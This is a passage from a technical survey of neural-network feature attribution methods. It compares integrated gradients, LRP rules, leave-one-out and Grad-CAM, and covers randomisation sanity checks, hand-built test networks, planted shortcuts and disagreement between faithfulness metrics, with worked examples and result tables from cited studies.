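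Zero can also be an arbitrary reference. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues added a constant to every input and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate, so that all later activations, the output and the gradients stayed the same. They argued that attributions should stay the same too, a property they called input invariance. Gradient times input failed this test, and so did integrated gradients when its reference stayed at zero.

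The example above shows the same effect without any change of bias. Adding 2 to both inputs leaves x₁ − x₂ unchanged, so y is still 2, but gradient times input now gives 5 and −3 instead of 3 and −1. Integrated gradients gives its original scores again if the reference is moved to (2, 2). Leave-one-out with zeros also changes, giving x₂ a score of −3. For a ReLU node, zero at least means "inactive", but for a node that varies between 9 and 10, most of the score reflects the distance to zero.

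### Where methods provably coincide

Some methods give identical scores under certain conditions. For example, the epsilon rule equals gradient times input in a ReLU network, provided that ε is negligible and the denominators include the biases. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, prove this by showing that the rule is ordinary backpropagation of gradients, except that it uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope at each non-linear function, and the two are equal for ReLU.

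If the network has no biases, integrated gradients from zero gives the same scores too. Scaling all the inputs by a positive number then scales every activation and the output by the same number, so no ReLU switches on or off along the straight line from zero to the input. The gradient is constant along that line, so its average equals the gradient at the input. The three methods therefore have identical rows in the table. Leave-one-out can still differ, because removing a single input moves off that line and may switch a ReLU off.

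*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) uses a Taylor expansion to split a network's output into effects of single inputs and effects of combinations of inputs. It then describes all fourteen methods by how they divide these effects among the inputs. Gradient times input, for example, gives each input only its own first-order term.

The proof is less relevant to current language models, many of which use smooth functions instead of ReLU. SiLU, for example, multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the input. At an input of 1, its ratio of output to input is 0.73 and its slope is 0.93. The gap is much wider for the older tanh function, which levels off at 1. At an input of 2, its ratio is 0.48 and its slope is 0.07, so the epsilon rule passes back almost seven times as much as the gradient does.

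The scores also depend on the size of ε. Arras and colleagues note that ε dampens scores most where the denominator is smallest, and they recommend computing the rule as gradient times input, which needs no ε. In the earlier example of near-cancelling contributions, +4 and −3.9 received scores of 120 and −117. With ε = 0.25, which Rao and colleagues use in the fully connected layers of image networks, they would receive about 34 and −33. The "LRP-epsilon" scores in two papers can therefore differ by a factor of more than three at such a node.

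### Same function, different scores

Two programs can compute the same function in different ways. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed that an attribution method should give both programs the same scores, a property they called implementation invariance. Gradients, integrated gradients and leave-one-out have this property because they depend only on the function. LRP lacks it in general because it also uses intermediate values, which depend on how the program computes the function.

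You et al. show that AttnLRP's attributions can depend on the order in which a program multiplies its inputs. Their example is the function f = x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. AttnLRP splits the attribution for each product equally between its two factors. If the program computes (x₁x₂)x₃, x₃ receives 12, and x₁ and x₂ receive 6 each. If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), x₁ receives 12, and x₂ and x₃ receive 6 each.

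| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, computed as (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AttnLRP, computed as x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Leave-one-out gives 24 to each input because setting any one of them to zero makes the product zero. These scores add up to 72, so no method that divides up the 24 could match them. Integrated gradients also divides up the 24, but it gives 8 to each input however the program groups them, so dividing up the total doesn't explain why x₁ and x₃ swap scores.

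Attention multiplies queries, keys and values, so the same problem can arise there. You et al. tested this on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, so that (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV) are equal. They built two networks with the same weights, one for each grouping, and both classified 85% of the digits correctly. They then compared the two networks' pixel scores by Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The correlation was 1.00 for integrated gradients and 0.79 for AttnLRP.

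An implementation-invariant method, which gives equivalent networks the same attributions, can still rank pixels quite differently from a leave-one-out removal test. The correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37 for integrated gradients, and 0.07 and −0.07 for AttnLRP in the two networks.

In an ordinary language model, the softmax sits between the two products and prevents this particular regrouping, so You and colleagues suggest only that standard attention may have the same problem. Applying one library to one model also gives the same grouping every time. But engineers do rewrite networks without changing their function, for example by merging a normalisation layer into its neighbour to make the network faster. Relevance can pass through normalisation layers in several ways, and Rao and colleagues merge these layers before applying LRP.

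Rao and colleagues also show how much a rewrite can change the scores. They build image networks that receive a grid of four pictures but classify each picture separately, so three of the four cannot affect a given output. They insert a linear layer with two extra neurons between the last convolutional layer and the classifier. One neuron sums all the activations from the three disconnected pictures, and the other computes the negative of that sum. The next layer gives both neurons equal weight, so they cancel and the output doesn't change.

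The relevance does change under the z-plus rule, which is the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 and produced the last row of the first table. Suppose the connected picture contributes 2 to a node with relevance 2, and the two extra neurons contribute 50 and −50. The z-plus rule gives the connected picture 2/52 of the relevance, or about 4%, and sends the other 96% to pictures that cannot influence the output. The epsilon rule would send 50 back through one extra neuron and −50 through the other, and the two would cancel. When Rao and colleagues tried the z-plus rule on VGG19, a standard image network, almost all the relevance moved to the disconnected pictures.

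The added neurons are contrived, but ordinary networks also contain large contributions that nearly cancel, and the z-plus rule credits the positive half of each pair in the same way. The example also shows how implementation invariance applies to internal nodes, even though they are part of an implementation. The change leaves the nodes of the last convolutional layer as they were, and the rest of the network still computes the same function of them, so their scores should not change.

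The choice of rule can change an attribution even when the network stays the same. Rao and colleagues measured how much of the positive relevance fell on the correct picture in a grid. With the gamma rule, little of the positive relevance at the input fell on that picture when γ was 0.01 or less, while higher values concentrated it there. Their explanation is that higher values suppress negative contributions, which preserves the signs that relevance has in the last layers. The more concentrated attributions therefore leave out part of what the network computes.

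### Tests on BERT

You et al. next compared the LRP variants in BERT, a 12-layer language model, on single sentences from film reviews (SST) and full-length film reviews (IMDB). They computed leave-one-out by masking one token at a time. They also ran a deletion test, which removes tokens in order of their scores, once starting with the lowest and once with the highest. The gap between the two outputs is large if the scores separate the tokens that matter from those that don't.

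| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: deletion gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants, although removing a word changes them. You et al. attribute its better match on SST to two errors in AttnLRP's softmax rule. First, when a head attends equally to every word by default, AttnLRP spreads relevance evenly over words that may have no effect. Second, the rule relies on the local slope of the softmax, which may be a poor guide to what happens when a word disappears completely. Ignoring the change in attention probably reduces accuracy on SST less than estimating it badly does.

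The paper describes AttnLRP as the better method on insertion and deletion tests, but its figures support this only for SST. AttnLRP leads on SST because the output falls further when the highest-scoring words are removed first, to 0.05 against 0.22 for CP-LRP. AttnLRP can do better on this test and still match leave-one-out less closely. Leave-one-out removes each word from an otherwise intact sentence, so it misses the importance of a word when another word can take its place, while a deletion test eventually removes both. Even the leave-one-out scores have a smaller gap on these tests than AttnLRP, though which test deserves more trust is a separate question.

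You and colleagues switched off AttnLRP's softmax rule in only some layers at a time to find which ones were responsible. On SST, switching it off in layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation with leave-one-out from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 from switching it off in all twelve. Switching it off in layers 1 to 6 raised it only to 0.29. Of the individual layers, layer 10 made the largest difference. The pattern on IMDB was weaker and partly opposite. Switching the rule off in the first seven layers raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30, but switching it off in the last two lowered it to 0.20. The evidence against the softmax rule in late layers therefore comes mostly from short sentences in one fairly small model.

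### Depth of explanation

Researchers often compare attribution methods that explain different amounts of the network. They usually apply integrated gradients to the pixels, so its attributions cover every layer. They usually apply Grad-CAM, which weights an image network's channels by their gradients, to the last convolutional layer, so it only covers the classifier on top. Rao and colleagues scored both methods by how much of the positive attribution fell on the correct picture. In VGG19, the two methods' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.30 across images. The correlations were moderate to strong when they applied various methods to the same final layer.

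Noise accounts for part of the remaining difference. Blurring the pixel scores from integrated gradients raised their correlation with Grad-CAM from 0.30 to 0.78 in VGG19, and from 0.16 to 0.48 in the deeper ResNet152.

Scores for internal nodes can similarly measure effects at different depths. CETT measures a neuron's contribution to the output of its own layer, while gradient times activation estimates the neuron's effect on the output of the network.

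### How large the disagreement is

Most users care about the top of the ranking. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them called the set of top features the most critical piece of information they get from these methods. The paper therefore measures feature agreement, the share of the top k features that two methods have in common:

$$\mathrm{FA}(a,b,k) = \frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(a) \cap \mathrm{top}_k(b)|}{k}$$

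The data on defendants have only seven features, and Krishna and colleagues compared the top five (k = 5). Two random sets of five out of seven share 3.6 features on average, so even random scores would have an average agreement of 0.71.

The other results varied with the type of data. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time when ranking the top 11 words, although gradients and gradient times input shared 61% of their top words. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which both work by altering parts of the input, shared 95% of their top regions. But when methods scored single pixels instead of regions, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001.

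It is also unclear which methods tend to agree on text. Krishna and colleagues found closer agreement among gradient-based methods. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) found the most agreement between LIME and a version of SHAP, and the least in pairs that included integrated gradients or gradient times input. In most pairs, agreement rose with k, the number of top-ranked features compared, as it would even between random lists.

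*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compared LRP with integrated gradients on internal nodes in four language models. The nodes were individual outputs of the models' linear layers, and each method scored them by their effect on whether the model refuses a harmful request. The two methods' top 1% of nodes had a Jaccard overlap (the number of shared nodes divided by the number on at least one list) of 3–6%, compared with 0.5% for a random list. Each list therefore shared only about 6–11% of its nodes with the other, so an engineer who switched methods would replace about nine tenths of the nodes in a filter that keeps the top 1%.

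Attribution methods overlap more when each selects a larger share of the nodes. Eswar and colleagues scored nodes by their effect on ordinary text prediction and had each method mark 30% of them for removal. The Jaccard overlap between the selections was 0.43–0.55, compared with about 0.18 expected by chance. The task also changed, so selection size may not explain the whole difference.

Some of the disagreement is sampling error. In Llama 3.1 8B, an LRP selection based on 8 texts had a Jaccard overlap of 0.63 with one based on 128 texts, again at 30%. LRP and integrated gradients, both based on 128 texts, had an overlap of about 0.5, so changing the sample size altered the selection almost as much as changing the method. At 10%, the overlap between the two LRP selections was only 0.51. Integrated gradients was somewhat more stable, with overlaps of 0.76 at 30% and 0.57 at 10%.

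Small changes in the score can also matter when labels guide the selection. Vankadaru and colleagues ranked the neurons of one layer by how well their activations separated hallucinated from correct answers, then repeated the ranking with CETT. Depending on the model, the two top-50 lists shared one to four neurons, and the top-500 lists shared 45 to 70. Under the formula that Gao and colleagues use, CETT multiplies a neuron's activation by a fixed length, which cannot affect how well that neuron separates the cases, so the difference would have to come from dropping the activation's sign or dividing by the layer's total. Detection worked about equally well with both scores, so many neurons probably carry similar information, and the choice among them is partly arbitrary.

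### Which disagreements are legitimate

Attribution methods can rank features differently and still be correct, because they measure different things. In f = 10x₁ + x₂, slope ranks x₁ first, but contribution can rank x₂ first. Changing the reference input also changes the comparison, for example from "compared with a black image" to "compared with an average image". Someone who wants to know which node to adjust and someone who wants to divide up the credit for an output should therefore not always expect the same list. Of the 25 data scientists in the interviews, 24 said that raw values from different methods are not comparable, but they still expected the methods to agree on the most important features and their order, which is too strong an expectation.

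This defence doesn't cover scores that change when a programmer regroups a multiplication or inserts neurons that cancel each other out, because the function, the method and the question all stay the same. It also doesn't cover a ranking that changes with the sample of texts, at least if the researcher presents the ranking as a fact about the model.

Different questions also cannot explain the disagreement when one method is used to approximate another with less compute. Anyone who uses LRP to approximate leave-one-out has to count a low correlation as an error. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar case for connections between nodes, comparing ACDC, which tests connections by patching them, with EAP-IG, which estimates the effect of patching from gradients. Their selections had a Jaccard overlap of 0.28–0.60 across five models, and the overlap tended to fall as the models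 grew. With the same number of connections, the ACDC selections preserved 79–99% of the original accuracy in the four larger models, while the EAP-IG selections preserved only 2–15%. Both methods are meant to find the connections the model needs, so a difference in questions cannot explain this gap.

People rarely settle such conflicts by asking what each method measures. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

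## Do the scores depend on what the network has learned?

An attribution score should reflect how a trained network arrives at its output, so it should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) builds a test on this idea. The test doesn't require knowing the correct scores, which makes it attractive when methods disagree.

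### The randomisation test

Adebayo and colleagues computed a map of pixel scores for a trained image network, replaced some of the weights with random numbers, computed the map again and measured how similar the two maps were. In the cascading version of the test, they worked back from the layer nearest the output towards the input, so each step removed more of the training. They also randomised single layers and left the others trained. Their largest network, Inception v3, was trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and they randomised it in 17 steps.

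Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, showed no change even in a completely random network. Part of that result came from a bug, confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019), that had kept the maps identical once the randomisation reached the early layers. In that paper's own runs, however, randomising the last layer, which makes the final choice between classes, still left the map unchanged.

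With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible in the maps after several steps of randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when the signs were included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Both methods multiply by the input, which explains the difference. Suppose three pixels have values 0, 10 and 200. Random gradients of 0.5, −0.8 and 0.3 give scores of 0, −8 and 60. A second random draw of −0.2, 0.6 and −0.4 gives 0, 6 and −80. The signs flip, but the order by absolute size stays the same because the pixel values mostly determine it. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also found that this multiplication carries the input's structure into the map whatever the weights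 are.

The same applies to hidden nodes. Gradient times activation tends to rank a very active node highly, even in an untrained network. A filter that ranks nodes by absolute score therefore selects them partly for how active they are.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Gradients again changed substantially. Integrated gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in sign, and on images of handwritten digits their maps still showed the digit. Someone could mistake such a map for a sensible explanation, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

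### How later layers lose their influence

Sixt and colleagues found the same insensitivity in several more methods, including common forms of LRP, and explained it for rules that pass back only positive contributions, such as the z-plus rule. At each layer, the z-plus rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix of non-negative entries, which are the shares that each upper node passes to each lower node.

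Take a network with two nodes per layer. Upper node 1 passes 0.7 of its relevance to lower node 1 and 0.3 to lower node 2, while upper node 2 passes on 0.4 and 0.6. If every layer has the same shares, going back one, two and three layers gives

$$
A=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix},\quad
A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0.61&0.52\\0.39&0.48\end{pmatrix},\quad
A^3=\begin{pmatrix}0.583&0.556\\0.417&0.444\end{pmatrix}
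$$

The left column shows the scores when all the relevance starts at the output node for "cat", and the right column shows them when it all starts at the output node for "dog". One layer back, the scores differ clearly, with 0.7 and 0.3 for "cat" and 0.4 and 0.6 for "dog". Three layers back, they are almost the same. The gap shrinks to three tenths of its size at every layer, so after ten layers it is about 0.000006, and both pairs of scores are about 0.571 and 0.429.

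A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one vector has rank one. Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices approaches such a matrix, provided that the matrices settle towards a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal:

$$\prod_{l=1}^{\infty} A_l = c\,\gamma^{\top}$$

Multiplying this product by any vector gives a multiple of c, so the later layers can change only the overall size or sign of the scores. Rescaling the map for display removes the difference in size. Fully connected layers meet the conditions. Convolutions converge more slowly because relevance passes only between neighbouring positions.

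Negative contributions can prevent this. Suppose the lower nodes contribute +2 and −1 to upper node 1, and +3 and −2 to upper node 2. The epsilon rule turns a relevance of (1, 0) into (2, −1), and a second identical layer turns it back into (1, 0). A relevance of (0, 1) becomes (3, −2) and then (0, 1) again, so the two explanations never merge. With the z-plus rule, lower node 1 would receive all the relevance in both cases, so the explanations would merge after one layer.

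Sixt and colleagues measured the effect on 200 ImageNet images. They put random relevance into a late layer of VGG-16 or ResNet-50, two standard image networks, and passed it back. They then compared the results of different random starts by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two results point in the same direction. Most of the methods with modified backward rules reached at least 0.99, even the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1, a setting that lets some negative relevance through and that the theorem does not cover. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and the epsilon rule without its stabiliser. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and it also converged when the researchers removed this interaction.

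They also tested VGG-16 on an image with a cat and a dog. The z-plus rule produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". After rescaling to the range 0 to 1, their difference had an L1 norm (the sum of absolute differences) of 0.000371. The VGG-16 map did change with randomisation when they used the epsilon rule for the last, fully connected layers and an alpha-beta rule for the rest, but mostly whole regions just became brighter or dimmer.

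*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a different explanation, based on how closely the attributions align with the input. This explanation also covers guided backpropagation, which does not multiply non-negative matrices.

Nwaigwe and colleagues used the alpha-beta rule to choose connections for their adversarial-image detector. The rank-one argument suggests that scores far from the output may carry little information about which class the network chose. The problem should be smallest for the relevance between the last two layers, which their classifier takes directly as input. Scores further back could still help detect an attack, because the shares depend on the activations, which change when the image is altered. But those scores would then mainly reflect the activations and weights of the early layers rather than the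 network's decision.

### The case against ranking methods by this test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues, most of whom had also helped to introduce LRP, objected to using the test to rank methods. They first noted that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly under randomisation, but clearly outperformed gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring regions of an image and measured the fall in output.

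Their first objection concerns the structural similarity index (SSIM), a common measure of how alike two images look. For the same patch in maps A and B, it is the product of two factors. The first compares the patches' average scores and equals 1 when these are the same. The second compares how the scores vary within the patch:

$$s(A,B)=\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c}$$

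where cov is the covariance, var the variance and c a small constant. Suppose both patches have the same mean and a variance of 1. If their covariance is 0.5, the SSIM is about 0.5. If one patch is pure noise, the covariance is zero and so is the SSIM, apart from the small constant. A low value counts as a good result in this test, so among maps without negative covariance, a method that returned random numbers would do best. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and mean squared error. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so the test can't separate their sensitivity to the weights from their noisiness.

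The other objection is that randomising the top of a network leaves much of it intact. Write the network as

$$f(x,\theta_R)=g\big(\phi(x),\theta_R\big)$$

where φ is the lower, trained part and g is the upper part with random weights θ_R. If φ does not respond to a pixel, the output can't respond to it either, whatever g does. A faithful method must give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above layer 12 and found that the surface of a lake, grass and skin remained irrelevant, while the outline of a fish and the features of a face remained relevant.

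Skip connections preserve even more of the original computation, because they copy activations past a layer and add them to its output. Randomising that layer therefore affects only one of the two terms. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original ones. The LRP map hardly changed, which correctly reflected how little the network had changed.

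Large activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose a node receives input from two equally large groups of nodes, and every activation in the strong group is at least ten times every activation in the weak group. With random weights drawn from a normal distribution around zero, and given that the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group matches it is at most

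$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{1}{10}\right)\approx 0.03$$

If there are 100 times as many weak nodes, the bound rises to 0.25, the same as for two groups of equal overall strength. The result therefore depends on strong activations not being too rare. Binder and colleagues estimated the probabilities from activations in three trained networks and found them rather low. The theorem covers a single node, and their evidence that the effect extends to whole networks is experimental.

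They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects an explanation at all, but not which of two passing methods is better. They point out that nobody deploys a network with random upper layers, so it is unclear what practical property the test measures. They suggest leaving out pixels the network does not respond to and subtracting whatever passes through skip connections, but these corrections would have to be adapted to each type of network.

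The reply is a convincing argument against ranking methods. It is a weaker defence of rules that pass back only positive contributions, because it explains why a faithful map should still somewhat resemble the original after randomisation, but not why the maps for a cat and a dog should be almost identical in a fully trained network.

### Results for transformers

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional image networks, and much less comes from transformers. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised all the weights of a vision transformer and compared the maps for 28 cases. Two unrelated rankings would share about 10% of their top tenth.

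| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's built-in explanation | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM on tokens | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

RISE, which covers the image with random masks, looks completely insensitive to the weights when measured by cosine similarity, but the top tenth of its scores overlaps no more than expected by chance. Smooth, positive maps produce this effect. For example, the scores (0.50, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.50) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998 but opposite rankings. *qZACH-ViT* describes integrated gradients as the most clearly sensitive method on all four of the paper's measures, but the method's top-tenth overlap of 0.225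 is the second highest in the table, which makes it the second least sensitive on that measure. Overlap is the most relevant measure for a filter that keeps the top nodes, and by it every method changed most of its selection.

Researchers have partly adapted the test since the reply. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM and compares maps by edge direction and by the rank correlation of absolute scores. But rank correlation still favours noise, and absolute values still hide changes of sign.

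In language models, CP-LRP and AttnLRP use the epsilon rule, which keeps negative contributions, so the rank-one theorem doesn't directly apply to them. But both methods multiply by activations, as gradient times input does, so very active nodes may still rank highly regardless of training. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that conclusions from sanity checks on images do not transfer directly to text, which is another reason to run the test on the model being studied.

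### Networks with known answers

Passing the randomisation test shows only that the scores depend on the weights in some way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient. To find out whether the scores are right, a researcher needs a network in which they already know what matters.

Rao and colleagues tested attribution methods on grids of four pictures. In their DiFull setting, only one picture is connected to a given output, so the other three cannot affect it and should receive no attribution. They used pictures that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence and computed 2,000 attributions per method. Each method's result is the share of its positive attribution that falls on the connected picture. Spreading the attribution evenly would give 0.25.

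Gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients did almost perfectly, which was guaranteed because the gradient for a disconnected picture is zero. Grad-CAM did worse. The grid contained two pictures of the same class, and Grad-CAM assigned credit to both, although only one was connected, because it averages each channel's gradient over all positions before multiplying by the activations. Suppose a channel has an activation of 2 in both pictures, and its gradient is 4 in the connected picture and 0 in the other three. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM gives both pictures a score of 2. Multiplying position by position would give 8 for the connected picture and 0 for the other.

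Averaging the gradients first can credit a channel for activity that never reaches the output, which matters for any filter that gives a whole channel one score. DiFull doesn't test whether a method picks the right pixels within the connected picture, so a method can get a perfect result and still produce noisy scores.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, set every weight of a network by hand so that they knew exactly which inputs it used. Designing only the data does not guarantee this. They trained a network on images in which objects in the centre and at the edge both determined the label, and it reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An attribution method that correctly ignored the centre would have been marked wrong if judged by the design of the data.

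Their main hand-built network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. It counts the pixels of several chosen colours and reports which colour is most common. To recognise a colour, it first has to recognise whole numbers, which it does with units of the form

$$I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

For whole numbers, this is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting I₍>5₎ from I₍>4₎ therefore leaves 1 only when x is 5. Three such detectors, one each for red, green and blue, identify a colour. Every pixel of a chosen colour matters equally, and background pixels do not matter.

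Zhang and colleagues compared each method's scores with this answer using the F1 score, which combines the share of attribution that falls on relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels that the method finds. A method needed an F1 score of at least 0.5 to pass. Integrated gradients failed with a black reference image but passed when the reference was the true background, a very dark grey with all three colour values at 20. Background pixels automatically score zero with the grey reference, but they can receive attribution with the black one. Occlusion, which covers parts of the image, also passed only with the right replacement colour.

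DeepSHAP, a method related to DeepLIFT, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. LIME passed or failed depending on the program that divided the image into regions. Zhang and colleagues also made some channels respond erratically to unfamiliar colours, and the insertion metric's ranking of the methods then had a correlation of only 0.02 with their true ranking.

One failure shows that a method does not work on every network, but passing on one network is only weak evidence that it works on others. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one, and they did not test transformers. The result for integrated gradients still matters for node filters, because a hidden node rarely has an obvious neutral value, and setting it to zero may be as wrong as using the black image was.

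### Planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks with deliberate faults and checked whether attribution maps revealed them. One network learned to tell birds from dogs using images in which every bird had a sky behind it and every dog a bamboo forest. It correctly classified 97% of pictures that showed only the background, so it had clearly learned to rely on the background.

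Most of the 15 methods highlighted the background. Compared with an ideal map that marked only the background, 13 methods had an SSIM between 0.44 and 0.70, while two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a more lenient standard, which weighted the ideal map by each method's own scores for the background without the animal and so partly compared each method with itself.

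The maps were much less useful for detecting wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared the maps for the mislabeled images with maps from a network that had learned the correct labels. The maps were similar for all methods, with a structural similarity (SSIM) between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical.

They also gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on clothing and to VGG-16, which was trained on ImageNet. For plain gradients, the maps from the two networks looked moderately similar (SSIM of 0.57), but their rankings were almost completely uncorrelated (rank correlation of −0.002). A detector that uses the scores could pick up a difference that a person looking at the maps would miss.

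In a study of 54 people, those shown gradient or SmoothGrad maps rated the normal network's readiness to sell at a median of 4 out of 5, and rated the network with the background shortcut at 2. Those shown integrated gradients rated both networks at 3. Participants rejected the networks with other faults more firmly, but mostly because they could see that the predicted labels were wrong.

The researchers knew to look for the background shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, considered an engineer who does not know what the fault is. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on pictures of dogs, and added a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to images it had assigned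 to other classes moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if the figure was below 10% for every signal.

They then showed tagged images to both kinds of network and measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map that marked only the tag. Each cell gives this similarity (SSIM) for the faulty network, then for the normal one.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
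|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag almost as strongly when the network ignored it, so a bright tag on a map is weak evidence that the network relies on the tag. For gradients on dog breeds, the normal network's map resembled the ideal map more closely than the faulty network's did. Guided backpropagation has the highest figures in both positions, as expected of a method that highlights visible structure whether or not the network uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

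If the engineer has only untagged images, the maps come from inputs that don't trigger the fault. On the hand X-rays, maps of these images from the faulty and normal networks had an SSIM of 0.35 to 0.39 for the three methods other than guided backpropagation. By Adebayo and colleagues' own rule of thumb, these values indicate only weak similarity, but they conclude that the maps would not alert anyone, and nothing in the maps pointed to a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown signals.

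A node filter built from ordinary inputs has the same weakness. A node that responds only to the tag is inactive on untagged images, so gradient times activation and LRP give it a score of zero and the filter drops it.

In a second user study, 200 people rated networks using SmoothGrad, two other kinds of explanation, or the predictions alone. No group clearly rejected the faulty network without a warning about possible shortcuts, and with a warning, only the TCAV users did. TCAV measures how strongly an output depends on a concept that the user supplies, so its users could test for the tag directly.

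## Can faithfulness tests show which method to trust?

Ordinary networks, unlike hand-built networks or those with planted faults, have no known answer to check an attribution against, so researchers usually test it by changing the input. If the scores are right, removing the highest-scoring inputs should change the output more than removing others. These tests can expose a method that does no better than random scores, but they are much worse at picking the best method, because different tests often favour different methods.

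Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, using a small network that sorts photographs into ten classes. They ran deletion tests on the pixels, in which the output should fall quickly when the highest-scoring pixels are removed first and stay high when the lowest-scoring ones are. They compared four attribution methods with an edge detector, which marks outlines in the image without using the network.

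When the test replaced the highest-scoring pixels first, gradient times input did best if the replacement was the average colour, and DeepSHAP did best if it was a random colour. When the test replaced the lowest-scoring pixels first, gradient times input came last, and the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP that gives only positive scores, did best. The edge detector did well on this test of faithfulness even though its map contained no information about the network, because it gives low scores to large plain areas, and painting over those areas removes little that the network needs.

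The rankings also changed from image to image within a single test. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings of the methods, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector.

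The averages over all 10,000 images were still very precise, so a published ranking may have tiny error bars and yet be a poor guide to the next image. That is a problem for a detector that selects nodes separately for each input. A low alpha doesn't prove that the test is wrong, because one method may really work better on some images than on others. The study also covers only one network, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as an illustration, not a general result.

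### Opposite rankings from one model

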